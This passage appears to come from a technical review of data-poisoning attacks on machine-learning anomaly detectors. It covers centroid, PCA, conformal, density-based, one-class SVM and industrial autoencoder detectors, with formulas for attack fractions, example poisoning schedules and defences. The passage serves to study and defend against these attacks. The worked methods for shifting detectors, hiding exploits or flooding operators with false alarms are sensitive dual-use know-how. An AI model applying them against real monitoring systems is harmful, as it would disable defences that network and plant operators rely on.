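Kloft and Laskov calculated this critical fraction for each of the 20 exploits. They trained a detector on 1,000 normal requests, set its radius so that it rejected 0.1% of normal traffic, and measured how far outside the ball each exploit lay. The nearest, an attack on the mail administration program ALT-N WebAdmin, lay 0.058 radii outside the ball and required 5.5%. The farthest, an attack on Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server, lay 0.179 radii outside and required 15.2%. Five exploits required less than 10%, and the other 15 required between 13% and about 15%.

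Simulations with different fractions of attacker-supplied data tested the predictions. The IIS attack, predicted to need 15.2% of the data, failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The WebAdmin attack, predicted to need 5.5%, failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The formula was accurate to within one or two percentage points for both the easiest and the hardest exploit, although these tests used a single set of traffic from one institution.

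An attack only just above the critical fraction is slow. By the formula, the IIS attack takes about three and a half windows of new data at 16% and about one and a half at 20%.

How hard it is to reach such fractions depends on the site's traffic. Kloft and Laskov expected it to be impractical on highly visible sites. For the IIS exploit, an attacker would have to send about 179,000 attack requests a day to a server that receives a million benign ones. A single computer can send that many, roughly two per second, though doing so unnoticed would probably be harder. On a server with 1,000 benign requests a day, the attacker would need to send only 179.

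All these attacks were meant to get a harmful input accepted, so the position of the exploit fixed both the direction and the distance the ball had to move. An attacker who wants only false positives can push the ball in any direction, and the formulas still hold because they don't depend on what lies ahead of the ball. Such an attacker can choose the direction in which attack points are easiest to construct, or the one that leaves the most benign inputs behind, but has to keep to it because pushes in opposite directions cancel out. This attacker also has no critical fraction to reach. With 3% of the data, an attacker could not have got any of the 20 exploits accepted, but could still have moved the ball by up to 0.031 radii. The detector would then have started to reject any benign inputs in the thin strip the ball no longer covered.

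## How a moved model comes to reject benign inputs, 2010 to 2012

When the ball moves, the false positive rate rises by the share of benign inputs that it no longer covers. A small move can raise the rate a lot if many benign inputs lie near the edge of the ball, but has little effect if nearly all of them lie well inside.

### Benign data near the boundary

Two simple calculations illustrate the rough range, but they are not measurements. They use displacements of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.25 radii, the maximums for attackers who supply 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data.

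In the first, benign data fills a disc evenly and the detector's ball starts as exactly that disc, so the false positive rate is zero. Moving the ball by D radii uncovers a crescent. The part still covered is the overlap of two equal circles, which gives a false positive rate of

α(D) = 1 − [2 arccos(D/2) − (D/2)√(4 − D²)] / π,

or roughly 2D/π for small D. At the three displacements the rate is 3.4%, 7.1% and 15.9%.

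In the second, each input is a single number, benign inputs follow a bell curve, and the detector rejects the most extreme 0.1% of them. Its edges lie 3.29 standard deviations on either side of the mean. After a displacement of D, one edge is 3.29(1 − D) standard deviations from the mean and the other is 3.29(1 + D) away. Adding the shares of benign inputs beyond the two edges gives rejection rates of 0.12%, 0.19% and 0.68%.

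On a network with a million benign events a day, the attacker with 20% of the data would add about 159,000 false alarms a day in the disc example and about 5,800 in the bell curve example. The disc example adds more because the outer tenth of the radius holds 19% of its data, compared with only 0.2% of the bell curve's. The bell curve also has some benign inputs beyond both edges from the start, so the moving ball gains a few on one side as it loses others on the opposite side, and for small displacements the gains and losses nearly cancel. The false positive rate therefore rises slowly at first and then much faster. Between the smallest and the largest displacement, D grows about fivefold and the number of extra false positives grows about thirtyfold.

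The same displacement makes the model reject more benign data in higher dimensions, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. If benign data fills the ball evenly, moving the ball by 0.053 of its radius leaves 3.4% of the data outside it in two dimensions, 6.8% in ten and 21% in 100.

If there is a margin between the benign inputs and the detector's boundary, an attacker can move the model some distance before it rejects any of them. The detector of web request lengths described earlier accepts 300 to 700 characters, while benign requests have between 350 and 650. An attacker can move its centre from 500 to 450, a quarter of the radius, without causing any false positives.

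### Rejected inputs stop pulling the centre back

The ceilings of 0.053, 0.111 and 0.25 hold only if the detector also learns from the benign points it rejects, as Kloft and Laskov assumed in their 2010 conference paper. In the full 2012 version, they let the detector discard those points, which creates a feedback loop. As the ball moves, benign points fall outside it and the detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back and the ball moves farther.

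One reason is that the attacker's share of the accepted data grows. If the detector rejects a share α of benign inputs, the effective poisoning fraction is

ν′ = ν / [ν + (1 − ν)(1 − α)].

An attacker who sends 10% of the data supplies 18% of what the detector learns from once it rejects half of all benign inputs. The other reason is that the detector rejects the benign points farthest behind its centre, which would have pulled hardest. In the disc example, the benign points it still accepts lie evenly around the midpoint between the old centre and the new one. On average each pulls only half as hard as a benign point would if the detector accepted them all. The attack then comes to rest where

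ν / (1 − ν) = (D/2)(1 − α(D)).

The next table compares the final false positive rates with and without the feedback loop:

| Poisoning fraction ν | Disc, no loop | Disc, with loop | Bell curve, no loop | Bell curve, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 7.2% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 17.0% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.68% | 0.73% |

The loop has little effect for the bell curve, because the detector rejects so few benign points. For the disc, it more than doubles the damage. Above a poisoning fraction of about 17%, the equation has no solution, so the ball keeps moving and eventually leaves the benign data altogether. At a fraction of 20%, this takes about 27 windows of new data. Just below the 17% threshold, the ball stops with about half of all benign inputs rejected. The bell curve has a similar threshold at about 34%.

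Balachandran (2026) found in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that newer detectors can come to reject benign inputs in a similar way without any attacker. Some of these detectors store inputs they have judged anomalous and give a new input a higher anomaly score if it resembles them. When a benign input is stored by mistake, similar benign inputs score higher and are more likely to be stored too. Suppose a share ρ of the stored entries are wrong, and the next entry is wrong with probability a + bρ. If b is below 1, the share of wrong entries settles at a/(1 − b). With a at 2%, that is 4% if b is 0.5 but 40% if b is 0.95. If b is 1 or more, the share rises toward 100%.

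Balachandran measured values of b just below 1 for this kind of detector. When anomalies were rare and arrived in bursts, more than 90% of the entries in the "anomalous" store were benign.

### A ceiling with a false positive limit

Kloft and Laskov proposed to interrupt the loop with a limit on the false positive rate. If the rate exceeds the limit α, they assume that the operator notices, the attack fails and the detector returns to a safe earlier state. They proved that the expected displacement then never exceeds

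(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

The formula is easier to read in the equivalent form

[ν/(1 − ν) + α] / (1 − α),

which is the earlier ceiling with two corrections. The detector rejects at most a share α of benign points, so at least 1 − α of the backward pull remains. This puts 1 − α in the denominator. The rejected points also lie mostly behind the original centre, so the accepted ones lie slightly ahead of it on average, by at most α radii. This adds α to the numerator.

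For an attacker with 5% of the data and a limit of 0.5%, the ceiling is

(0.05 + 0.005 × 0.95) / (0.95 × 0.995) ≈ 0.058 radii,

compared with 0.053 without the feedback loop. A strict limit therefore makes the loop almost harmless. With a limit of 10%, the same attacker's ceiling would be about 0.17 radii, more than three times as high.

The formal rule in the 2012 version of the article appears to contain a misprint. It lets the detector keep updating if it accepts *at most* a share 1 − α of benign inputs, and otherwise resets it. Taken literally, this would reset a detector that works well and let a badly poisoned one keep updating. The inequality should read "at least". Kloft and Laskov's 2010 preprint has the same inequality. Their explanation and proof use the correct direction, so the bound still holds.

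The proof also requires benign data to be symmetric around the starting centre along the direction of the attack. Otherwise, a reset could move the centre in the attacker's direction. Kloft and Laskov acknowledge that kernels can violate this condition, although their predictions were close to the results on real web traffic.

### False positives on real web traffic

To choose a limit, Kloft and Laskov measured how much poisoning raises the false positive rate. As before, they trained the detector on 1,000 requests and set it to reject 0.1% of normal traffic. They then fed it a mixture of normal requests and attack points that pushed the ball towards an exploit for Microsoft's IIS 5.0 web server. At each of 10,000 steps, they measured the false positive rate on 500 held-out normal requests. They ran each attack ten times and recorded the highest rate at any step of any run.

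The rates were low, and the graph's scale ends at 1% even though it covers poisoning fractions up to 25%. These rates are much closer to those for the bell curve than to those for the disc, which suggests that few normal requests lay near the part of the edge that the attack uncovered. This also explains why the simple ceiling, which ignores the feedback loop, predicted so well which attacks on this traffic would succeed. Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5% as a reasonable alarm level based on these results.

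With only 500 held-out requests, each rejection changes the measured rate by 0.2 percentage points. The starting rate of 0.1% therefore corresponds to half a request, and a 0.5% limit triggers the alarm at the third rejection. Recording the highest value over many steps and runs also tends to pick out chance peaks, which would make the attack look more disruptive than it was.

The attack moved the model toward one exploit rather than in the direction that would make it reject the most benign requests. An attacker who wanted only false positives might therefore cause more of them than this experiment did, even on the same traffic.

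### Halting updates

Kloft and Laskov therefore propose, as a defence, that the detector stop learning when the false positive rate passes the limit. The ball then stays where it is, or returns to its last safe position, until someone investigates.

This works only if the operator can measure the false positive rate, and to do that they must know which inputs are benign. The experiment had a clean set of held-out requests, but a detector in use receives a mix of benign and attack inputs. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough for a reliable estimate, and only then training the detector on it. But the stored data can contain attack points, which are designed to be accepted and so lower the overall rejection rate. If attack points make up 20% of the data and the detector rejects 0.6% of benign inputs, it rejects only 0.48% of all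 inputs, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

A small clean sample also causes false halts. A healthy detector that rejects 0.1% of benign requests will reject three or more out of 500, enough to stop learning, about 1.4% of the time. If the operator checked 500 fresh requests every hour, this would happen about once every three days. With 10,000 requests per check, a healthy detector would reject about ten and the limit would be 50, so false halts would almost never happen.

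An attacker can also cause a halt on purpose. If the operator counts every alarm as a possible false positive, the attacker doesn't have to poison anything. On a site that gets a million benign requests a day and normally rejects 0.1% of them, about 4,000 junk requests would push the share of rejected requests above 0.5%. If the operator counts only rejections of requests known to be benign, the attacker has to move the ball, which takes about 17% of the data in the bell curve example but only about 0.4% in the disc example.

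Once a detector stops learning, ordinary change in the data can make it reject more benign inputs. Balachandran tested detectors whose thresholds were set on training data and never adjusted. They should have rejected 10% of benign inputs but rejected 19.4% on average, with no attacker involved. Returning a detector to a safe state has a similar drawback, since it also undoes whatever the detector has legitimately learned since then. Kloft and Laskov warn that setting the limit too low would stop learning almost permanently.

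If the limit is too high, an attacker can cause many false alarms without triggering the halt. In the bell curve example, an attacker with slightly less than 17% of the data would raise the number of false alarms from 1,000 to almost 5,000 a day. The limit caps this damage but does not prevent it. This matters less if the aim is to keep an exploit out, which is what Kloft and Laskov designed the defence for.

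A detector can also keep learning but use a trusted reference set to decide which inputs to learn from. This set is benign data that the operator has collected and stored where the attacker could not influence it. Balachandran built a gate that does this for detectors that store past inputs. It compares each candidate only with the reference set, so a mistake in the store cannot lead to further mistakes. The share of wrong entries in the store never exceeded 11.1% in the main tests, and the detector rejected 5.6% of benign inputs on average, against a permitted 10%. But on this data it was no better at telling anomalies from benign inputs than a detector that never adapted.

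### Moving the threshold instead of the centre

An attacker can also make a detector reject benign inputs by shrinking the ball. Kloft and Laskov ruled this out by fixing the radius, but many detectors learn their threshold from data, and how vulnerable they are depends on the rule they use to set it.

A common rule is to take a quantile of the training scores, so that a chosen share α of them lies above the threshold. Suppose that an attacker supplies a share ν of the training data and all the attack points score below the threshold. The scores above it then all belong to benign points, which make up only 1 − ν of the data. The false positive rate becomes

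α / (1 − ν).

With a target of 1%, an attacker raises the rate to 1.11% by supplying 10% of the data and to 2% by supplying half of it.

Conformal outlier detection is a more careful version of the same rule. It compares the score of a new input with those of n reference points that the model was not trained on, and computes

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

The detector rejects an input if its p-value is at most α, the target false positive rate. With 999 reference points and a target of 1%, it rejects an input if no more than nine of them score at least as high as the input. If the reference points and the new benign inputs come from the same distribution, the false positive rate is at most α, however poor the scores are.

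*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) examines how contamination affects this guarantee. Its general bound is approximately α/(1 − ν) in the worst case, when every contaminating point scores below the threshold. Ordinary outliers usually score high, which raises the threshold, so the detector rejects benign inputs less often than the nominal rate. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) also distinguishes low-scoring contamination, which can increase benign rejections, from high-scoring contamination, which doesn't.

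Bashari and colleagues also tested ways to clean the reference data, using six sets of images and a target of 1%. The average false positive rates were:

| Cleaning method | 1% outliers in the data | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Remove as many of the highest scores as there are outliers | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Check the 50 highest scores by hand and remove only real outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

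Automatic trimming did more harm than the contamination, because it also removed unusual but benign points. An attacker could exploit this by adding low-scoring points. If these make up 5% of the reference data and the operator responds by deleting the highest-scoring 5%, every deleted point is benign. The false positive rate would then rise from 1% to about 6.3%, compared with 1.05% from the attack points alone. Checking the highest-scoring points by hand avoids this but doesn't find the attack points, because their scores are low.

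An attacker gains much more by replacing reference points than by only adding them. Dubey, Guha and colleagues (2025) treat the two cases separately in *LLmFPCA-detect*, a method for finding unusual histories in dated texts such as customer reviews. If an attacker replaces the highest-scoring 5% of the reference points with low-scoring ones, the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 6%, because the replaced share is added to the 1% target. Dubey and colleagues correct for this by counting every point that might have been replaced as if it had scored higher than the new input. With a small reference set, this correction can prevent the detector from rejecting anything. For example, with 40 reference points and an allowance for four replacements, p can never fall below about 0.12, which is too high for a detector with a target of 10%.

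An attacker who can only send new data normally cannot delete the highest scores, but a detector can delete them itself if it recalculates its quantile using only inputs it has accepted. Each new training window then lacks the highest scores from the previous one. Even without an attacker, a detector with a target false positive rate of 1% would reach about 10.5% after its window had been replaced ten times. Dubey and colleagues avoid this by never using a reference point's score as a reason to remove it.

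If attackers can only add points and the operator knows an upper limit for ν, aiming for α(1 − ν) instead of α keeps the false positive rate at or below α, however the attack points score. Balachandran used this idea to set thresholds on live data, with an estimated upper limit for the contamination. In all 1,695 tests where the data had drifted, the false positive rate stayed within its 10% target, and it averaged 4.2%. However, the detector typically caught only about two thirds as many anomalies as it would have with an ideal threshold.

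Another common rule puts the threshold at the mean score plus k standard deviations. It is easier to manipulate, because every score affects the result and not just its position above or below the threshold. The attacker does best to give all attack points the same score, slightly below the benign mean, which lowers both the mean and the standard deviation. The threshold then falls from k benign standard deviations above the benign mean to

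√(k²(1 − ν) − ν).

If benign scores follow a bell curve and k is 3, the two rules start with the same false positive rate but respond differently:

| Poisoning fraction ν | Quantile | Mean plus three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| 5% | 0.142% | 0.18% |
| 10% | 0.150% | 0.23% |
| 20% | 0.169% | 0.41% |
| 50% | 0.270% | 2.3% |

Very low scores can work against the attacker here. If 10% of the data scores five standard deviations below the benign mean, the overall spread grows so much that the threshold rises to about 4.8, and false positives almost disappear.

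Recalculating a quantile threshold from all recent inputs, including rejected ones, also limits the false positives that a moved centre can cause. The detector rejects a share α of the data wherever its centre is, so it rejects at most α/(1 − ν) of the benign inputs. But the ball has to grow to keep this limit. In the disc example, a ball displaced by 0.25 radii would need a radius about a fifth larger to reject only 1% of benign inputs. The larger ball accepts more harmful inputs and lets the attacker place the next attack points farther out.

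## What poisoning does to other kinds of detector, 2009 to 2026

A centroid detector accepts inputs inside a ball of fixed size, so if the ball moves to take in new inputs on one side, the detector starts rejecting inputs it used to accept on the other. Many other detectors don't have this constraint. When they learn attack points as normal, the region they accept usually grows, so they miss more attacks but don't reject more benign inputs. By this reasoning, false positives should rise only if poisoning moves, narrows or reshapes the region so that some benign data ends up outside it. This rule is hard to test because most research since 2009 has studied attackers who want to hide an attack, and researchers have measured missed attacks far more often than false positives.

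### Network traffic and the rotating subspace

Traffic volumes on the links of an internet backbone follow a few common patterns, such as the daily cycle. In 2004, Lakhina, Crovella and Diot built a detector on this fact, using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. Let y be the list of traffic volumes on all links in a five-minute interval, and m the average of y in the training data. PCA finds K directions v₁, …, v_K, each a vector of length 1, and the detector removes from y everything that lies along them:

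e = (y − m) − Σ [vₖ · (y − m)] vₖ.

The detector raises an alarm if the squared length of the remainder, ‖e‖², exceeds a threshold. On Abilene, a US research network with 12 nodes, four directions capture most of the variation in 54 link measurements.

An input can lie far from the average without triggering a PCA detector's alarm if it differs from the average in a direction in which the training data also varies widely. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) considers an attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. During the training week, the attacker sends varying amounts of junk traffic, or chaff, along that route. The route's volume then varies so much that PCA turns one of its directions towards it, and the later flood resembles ordinary variation.

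A small example shows how this affects both kinds of error. Suppose traffic varies in two independent directions and follows a bell curve in each, with a standard deviation of 10 in the daily pattern and 1 along the target route. The detector keeps only the daily pattern and sets its threshold at 3, which is three standard deviations of the remainder. It rejects 0.27% of benign measurements and easily catches a flood of 12 units.

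If the attacker adds 10 units of chaff in a random half of the training intervals, the standard deviation along the route rises to 5.1 and the retrained threshold to 15.3, so the detector misses the flood and produces almost no false positives. With 40 units of chaff, the route varies more than the daily pattern, so the detector treats the route as its normal direction and misses floods of any size along it. The daily pattern is now in the remainder, but the retrained threshold is 30, so the false positive rate is still 0.27%. With the old threshold of 3, the detector would reject 76% of benign measurements. Rotating the subspace can therefore cause many false positives, but relearning the threshold from the same data prevents them here.

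### What ANTIDOTE measured

Rubinstein and colleagues compared three attackers who know different amounts about the traffic. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the current traffic at the node where the chaff enters and adds chaff only when that traffic is above average, adding more the further above average it is. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. This is unrealistic but gives an idea of the worst case. Even this attacker does best by putting all the chaff on the route of the planned flood.

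The group trained the detector on one week of Abilene traffic and simulated a flood on each of 144 routes in each five-minute interval of the next week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When chaff raised the average traffic on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28% with the locally informed attacker and 38% with the globally informed one. An earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported a rise in the miss rate from 4% to 24% for the same amount of extra traffic.

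A patient attacker can spread the poisoning over several retrainings. In this "Boiling Frog" attack, traffic on the poisoned links grew by 5% a week, and after three weeks the detector missed half of the floods. The detector discarded any training data it flagged as anomalous, but this removed only about 5% of the chaff. The test used simulated traffic without long-term drift, because the real Abilene traffic changed so much that even the unpoisoned detector did not work consistently from one week to the next.

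In the one-week tests, the detection rate and the false alarm rate both fell as the amount of chaff grew. If the operator then lowers the threshold to catch more attacks, the detector flags more benign traffic. With 20% extra traffic, the detector's average performance was close to random guessing, so an operator who wanted to catch 80% of floods would have had to accept alarms on nearly 80% of benign measurements.

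The false alarm rates may also be too low. The group obtained benign examples by fitting a smooth forecast to each route and keeping only the intervals in which every route stayed close to its forecast. This excludes irregular but legitimate traffic, which a detector is most likely to reject. In 2008 the group announced plans to design attacks that raise this detector's false positive rate, but the 2009 study also concerned hidden attacks.

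### A robust replacement for principal components

PCA is easy to poison because it looks for large variance, and a few extreme values can dominate a variance. ANTIDOTE, the group's replacement, instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation,

1.486 × median |rᵢ − median(r)|,

where the rᵢ are the training data's positions along a candidate direction. In the example above, suppose the attacker adds 40 units of chaff in one interval out of ten. The standard deviation along the route rises from 1 to 12, overtaking the daily pattern, but the median-based measure rises only to about 1.15. The protection fails if half of the intervals contain chaff, because the median then depends on the attacker's data too.

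The robust subspace also needed a new threshold. The original formula assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve, but those of the robust subspace had many more large values. According to Nelson, the robust detector would have rejected an unacceptable amount of normal traffic with the old formula. ANTIDOTE therefore sets its threshold from a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values, and uses medians to fit that distribution.

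Nelson describes ANTIDOTE's increase in false positives and false negatives on clean data as "insignificant". When a locally informed attacker added 10% chaff, ANTIDOTE's trade-off between the two errors worsened only slightly, while ordinary PCA's became much worse. Nelson also says ANTIDOTE had a significantly lower false positive rate under poisoning. Chaff reduced the original detector's false alarms at its own threshold, so this advantage presumably applies when both detectors catch the same share of attacks.

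The group had already found in 2008 that keeping more directions does not protect ordinary PCA. The number of directions is also hard to choose even when there is no attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that the detector was difficult to tune on two backbone networks. Nelson notes that they saw ordinary routing outages distort the subspace as well.

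### Flooding a detector with legitimate data

Some attackers aim to cause false positives. *Random Partitioning Forest for Point-Wise and Collective Anomaly Detection* (Marteau, 2020) describes a flooding attack, in which an attacker sends large amounts of legitimate data that lies near the detector's boundary. The detector rejects much of this data, raising so many false alarms that the operator can no longer use it.

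Marteau tested this on a detector made of many random trees. Each tree divides the training data into small cells, and an input's anomaly score depends on how far it is from the centre of the training data in its cell. The benign data formed a ring. The test traffic consisted of 1,000 benign points and a cluster of ten attack points that partly overlapped the ring. The flood added 50 legitimate points close to that cluster.

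The flood raised the equal error rate from 8.6% to 16.9%. This rate is measured at the threshold where the share of benign inputs the detector rejects equals the share of attacks it misses, not at a threshold an operator has already set. If 86 of the 1,000 benign points were above the threshold before the flood, and the detector also rejected all 50 flood points, the false positive rate would be 136 out of 1,050, or 13%. The rest of the increase must come from a different threshold or a different random sample. With only ten attack points, each one changes the share of missed attacks by ten percentage points.

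In this test, the flood points reached the detector only in operation and never entered the training data. The model therefore stayed the same, and the other 1,000 benign points were no more likely to exceed a given threshold than before. Marteau also lists flooding separately from poisoning, which requires access to the training data. Under Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy, flooding of this kind is an exploratory availability attack.

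The flood would become poisoning if the operator later retrained the detector on that traffic. A detector that can extend the region it accepts would probably learn to accept the flood points, which would end those false alarms but could hide attacks nearby. A centroid detector would instead shift its centre towards the flood and reject benign data on the opposite side.

Marteau also tried a score that compares how often inputs land in each cell with how often training data did. A flood sends unusually many inputs to some cells, so this score can distinguish it from normal traffic. With this score, the equal error rate rose only from 0 to 0.7%. The method requires scoring inputs in batches, and Marteau warns that it doesn't work if the unusual inputs make up only a small part of a batch.

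### Attack points around a harmful input

Density-based detectors accept an input if enough training points lie near it. In *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, Bhargava (2019) derived estimates of the expected minimum number of attack points needed to get a harmful input past three detectors: DBSCAN, the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine. The attacker places these points around the harmful input until it no longer looks isolated. Bhargava compared the estimates with the numbers that real anomalies in standard datasets required.

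In *Poisoning Attacks against Anomaly Detection Techniques*, Bhargava (2019) found that controlling 0.01% of the training data, or 100 points in a million, was enough to attack a one-class support vector machine on one chosen input. An attacker needed at least 5.5% of the data to move Kloft and Laskov's centroid detector far enough to accept a harmful input. With a density-based detector, the attacker only has to add an accepted region where the harmful input lies, rather than move the whole model.

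DBSCAN counts a point as part of a dense region if at least a set number of points lie within a set distance of it, and treats points outside all dense regions as outliers. If the required number is 100, about 100 attack points beside a harmful input are enough to stop DBSCAN from treating it as an outlier, however much benign data there is elsewhere. The attack cannot cause false positives as long as both settings stay fixed, because adding points never reduces the number of neighbours a benign input has. The same holds for a detector that scores an input by its distance to the fifth-nearest training point, since adding points never increases that distance.

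The local outlier factor is an exception. It divides the average density around an input's neighbours by the density around the input, and a ratio well above 1 marks an outlier. Suppose the detector uses 20 neighbours, and a benign input in a region of even density is about 1 away from its nearest 20. Its ratio is about 1. An attacker then adds 21 points about 0.01 apart, closer to the input than any benign neighbour but still almost 1 away. The input's 20 nearest neighbours are now all attack points, and the density around them is roughly 100 times the density around the input, so the ratio rises to nearly 100 and the detector rejects the input.

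The attacker reshapes the accepted region by adding clusters of points that look normal because each point has close neighbours of equal density. But each cluster affects only nearby benign inputs, so raising the overall false positive rate would take many clusters. Bhargava's attacks aim to hide harmful inputs, and the estimates do not cover this case.

Bhargava also developed a defence that looks for the drift that attack points cause. It could detect an ongoing attack, but it made the anomaly detector less accurate.

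### One-class support vector machines and system calls

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data but may leave a set share of it outside, such as 1%. With a suitable kernel, it tends to leave out the most isolated points. If an attacker adds points clustered around a harmful input, that input can become less isolated than the outermost benign data. The boundary then includes the harmful input and excludes a few more benign points.

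This trade limits the false positives but not the missed attacks. If the machine leaves a share α of the training data outside its boundary and every attack point ends up inside, it rejects α/(1 − ν) of its benign training data, the same share as with a quantile threshold.

In *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) tested larger attacks on a detector that monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They represented each recording of a program by how often the program made each kind of call. They added recordings of real attacks to the normal training data, choosing those nearest to the detector's boundary, those farthest from it, or a combination selected by an optimisation method to do the most damage.

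The farthest recordings did the most harm. With fewer than one attack recording for every ten benign ones, accuracy fell as low as 50%. Zhang and colleagues do not give separate error rates, but half of their test set was benign, so

accuracy = 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed) / 2.

At 50% accuracy, the rates of missed attacks and rejected benign inputs add up to 100%, so the detector could have accepted every input or rejected every input. Accepting every input is far more likely, because the attack recordings widened the region the detector accepts, and the detector can leave only a small share of its benign training data outside that region.

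The public dataset in this test may exaggerate the effect. It contains 833 normal recordings, about 750 of which were used for training and 83 for testing. The balanced test set also needed 83 attack recordings, and poisoning at the 10% level needed another 75, for a total of 158. The dataset has only 91 to 125 recordings of each kind of attack that Zhang and colleagues used, so some of the poison must have also been in the test set, been repeated, or come from another kind of attack. The detector would accept any poison recordings in the test set because it had learned them as normal.

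As a defence, Zhang and colleagues ran DBSCAN on the training data and deleted the outliers. Accuracy returned to about its original level, and sometimes exceeded it. They required 100 neighbours for a dense region, so 75 attack recordings could not form one on their own. A larger group could form one, but the system alerts an expert if it finds more than one cluster. Deleting outliers can raise the false positive rate, as automatic trimming did in Bashari and colleagues' tests. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures do not separate any added false positives from the additional attacks caught.

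### Industrial detectors that retrain on sensor data

In industrial plants, anomaly detectors compare sensor readings with the values a model predicts. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, were the first to poison neural networks that do this and keep retraining during operation. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when the largest error among all sensors stays above a threshold for a series of consecutive readings, so a brief spike doesn't cause a false alarm.

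The attacker controls one or more sensors and wants, for example, to report a low water level while a tank overflows. Because the detector would normally notice the false reading, the attacker changes the readings in steps, each small enough to avoid an alarm, and lets the detector retrain on them. A simple version interpolates between normal readings and the planned false ones. A more elaborate version works backwards through the network's training to calculate how changing the poisoned readings would affect the final error on the planned attack.

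After each simulated retraining, the attacker's program checks whether the planned attack would go unnoticed and whether clean validation data would still pass without alarms. If either check fails, it calculates a new poisoned signal. If that signal would trigger an alarm, the program keeps the last one that did not and continues in smaller steps.

By this definition, an attack fails if it causes false alarms on the normal validation data. Because the experiment sets this condition, the success of these attacks cannot show how many benign readings a poisoned autoencoder would reject. But Kravchik and colleagues say that the condition makes the attacker's task harder, which suggests that poisoning an autoencoder can cause false alarms as a side effect. This is probably because a network of limited size that learns to reconstruct false readings may reconstruct some normal ones less well. An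 attacker who wanted false alarms could ignore the condition.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to more datasets and a simulated chemical plant. Unlike a recorded dataset, a working plant responds to what the attacker does. If a poisoned sensor reports a low level, the controller may open a valve, which changes the readings of other sensors. This can make the poison easier to detect and the attack less effective.

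### Eleven detectors on the same water-treatment data

Results from different datasets are hard to compare, so Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues tested 11 detectors on data from one water-treatment testbed (*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, 2026). They contaminated the training data by adding randomly chosen attack measurements, adding the attack measurements closest to the average of the normal data, or adding random noise to some of the normal measurements. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data.

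Ozbek and colleagues summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and is 1 for a perfect detector. They also give the share of attacks missed but no false positive rates. The rates on clean data follow from the other figures, because attacks made up 12.14% of the test data. The last column gives the result of that calculation for seven of the detectors:

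| Detector | F1 on clean data | Largest fall in F1 | False positive rate on clean data (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.4% |
| Local outlier factor | 0.88 | 0.66 | 1.5% |
| Fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.6% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.4% |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.1% |

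The detectors that compare an input with its nearest training points were among the best on clean data and the worst after contamination. Adding 1% of random attack measurements cut the F1 score of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.85 to 0.335. This fits Bhargava's finding that a few points near a harmful input are enough to hide it. The effect is probably smaller than this test suggests, because Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so measurements from neighbouring moments of one attack could be in both the poison and the test set. Noise in the normal measurements had little effect on any detector, but Ozbek and colleagues tested only one fairly low level of noise.

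The F1 score does not show which kind of error increased. The nearest-neighbour detector would score 0.335 if it missed 80% of attacks with no false positives, or if it caught every attack but rejected 55% of benign measurements. It missed more than roughly 70% of attacks in at least one test. If it missed 70% in this one, its false positive rate was about 7%, ten times as high as on clean data.

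Poisoning can raise this detector's false positive rate if the threshold is reset afterwards, even though extra training points can only lower its anomaly scores. After each contamination, Ozbek and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on clean validation data with labelled attacks. When poisoning has lowered the scores of attacks, that threshold may also be lower and reject more benign inputs. The researchers note that a low share of missed attacks can come with more false alarms. An operator who notices missed attacks and makes the detector stricter would also reject more benign inputs, even though the attacker only wanted to hide an attack.

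PCA and the one-class support vector machine did much better in Ozbek and colleagues' study than in the earlier ones. Rubinstein's attackers shaped their chaff to turn the subspace in a particular direction, and Zhang's attackers did the most harm when they picked the recordings farthest from the boundary. Ozbek and colleagues added attack data either at random or according to its distance from the average, without adapting it to the detector, and they describe their attacks as weaker than the worst case. They also set each threshold on validation data that the attacker could not alter, whereas Rubinstein's detector relearned its threshold from the poisoned traffic. Their results therefore don't show that PCA or support vector machines would resist an attacker who knows which detector the plant uses.

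## Why poisoning is mistaken for ordinary drift, 2018 to 2026

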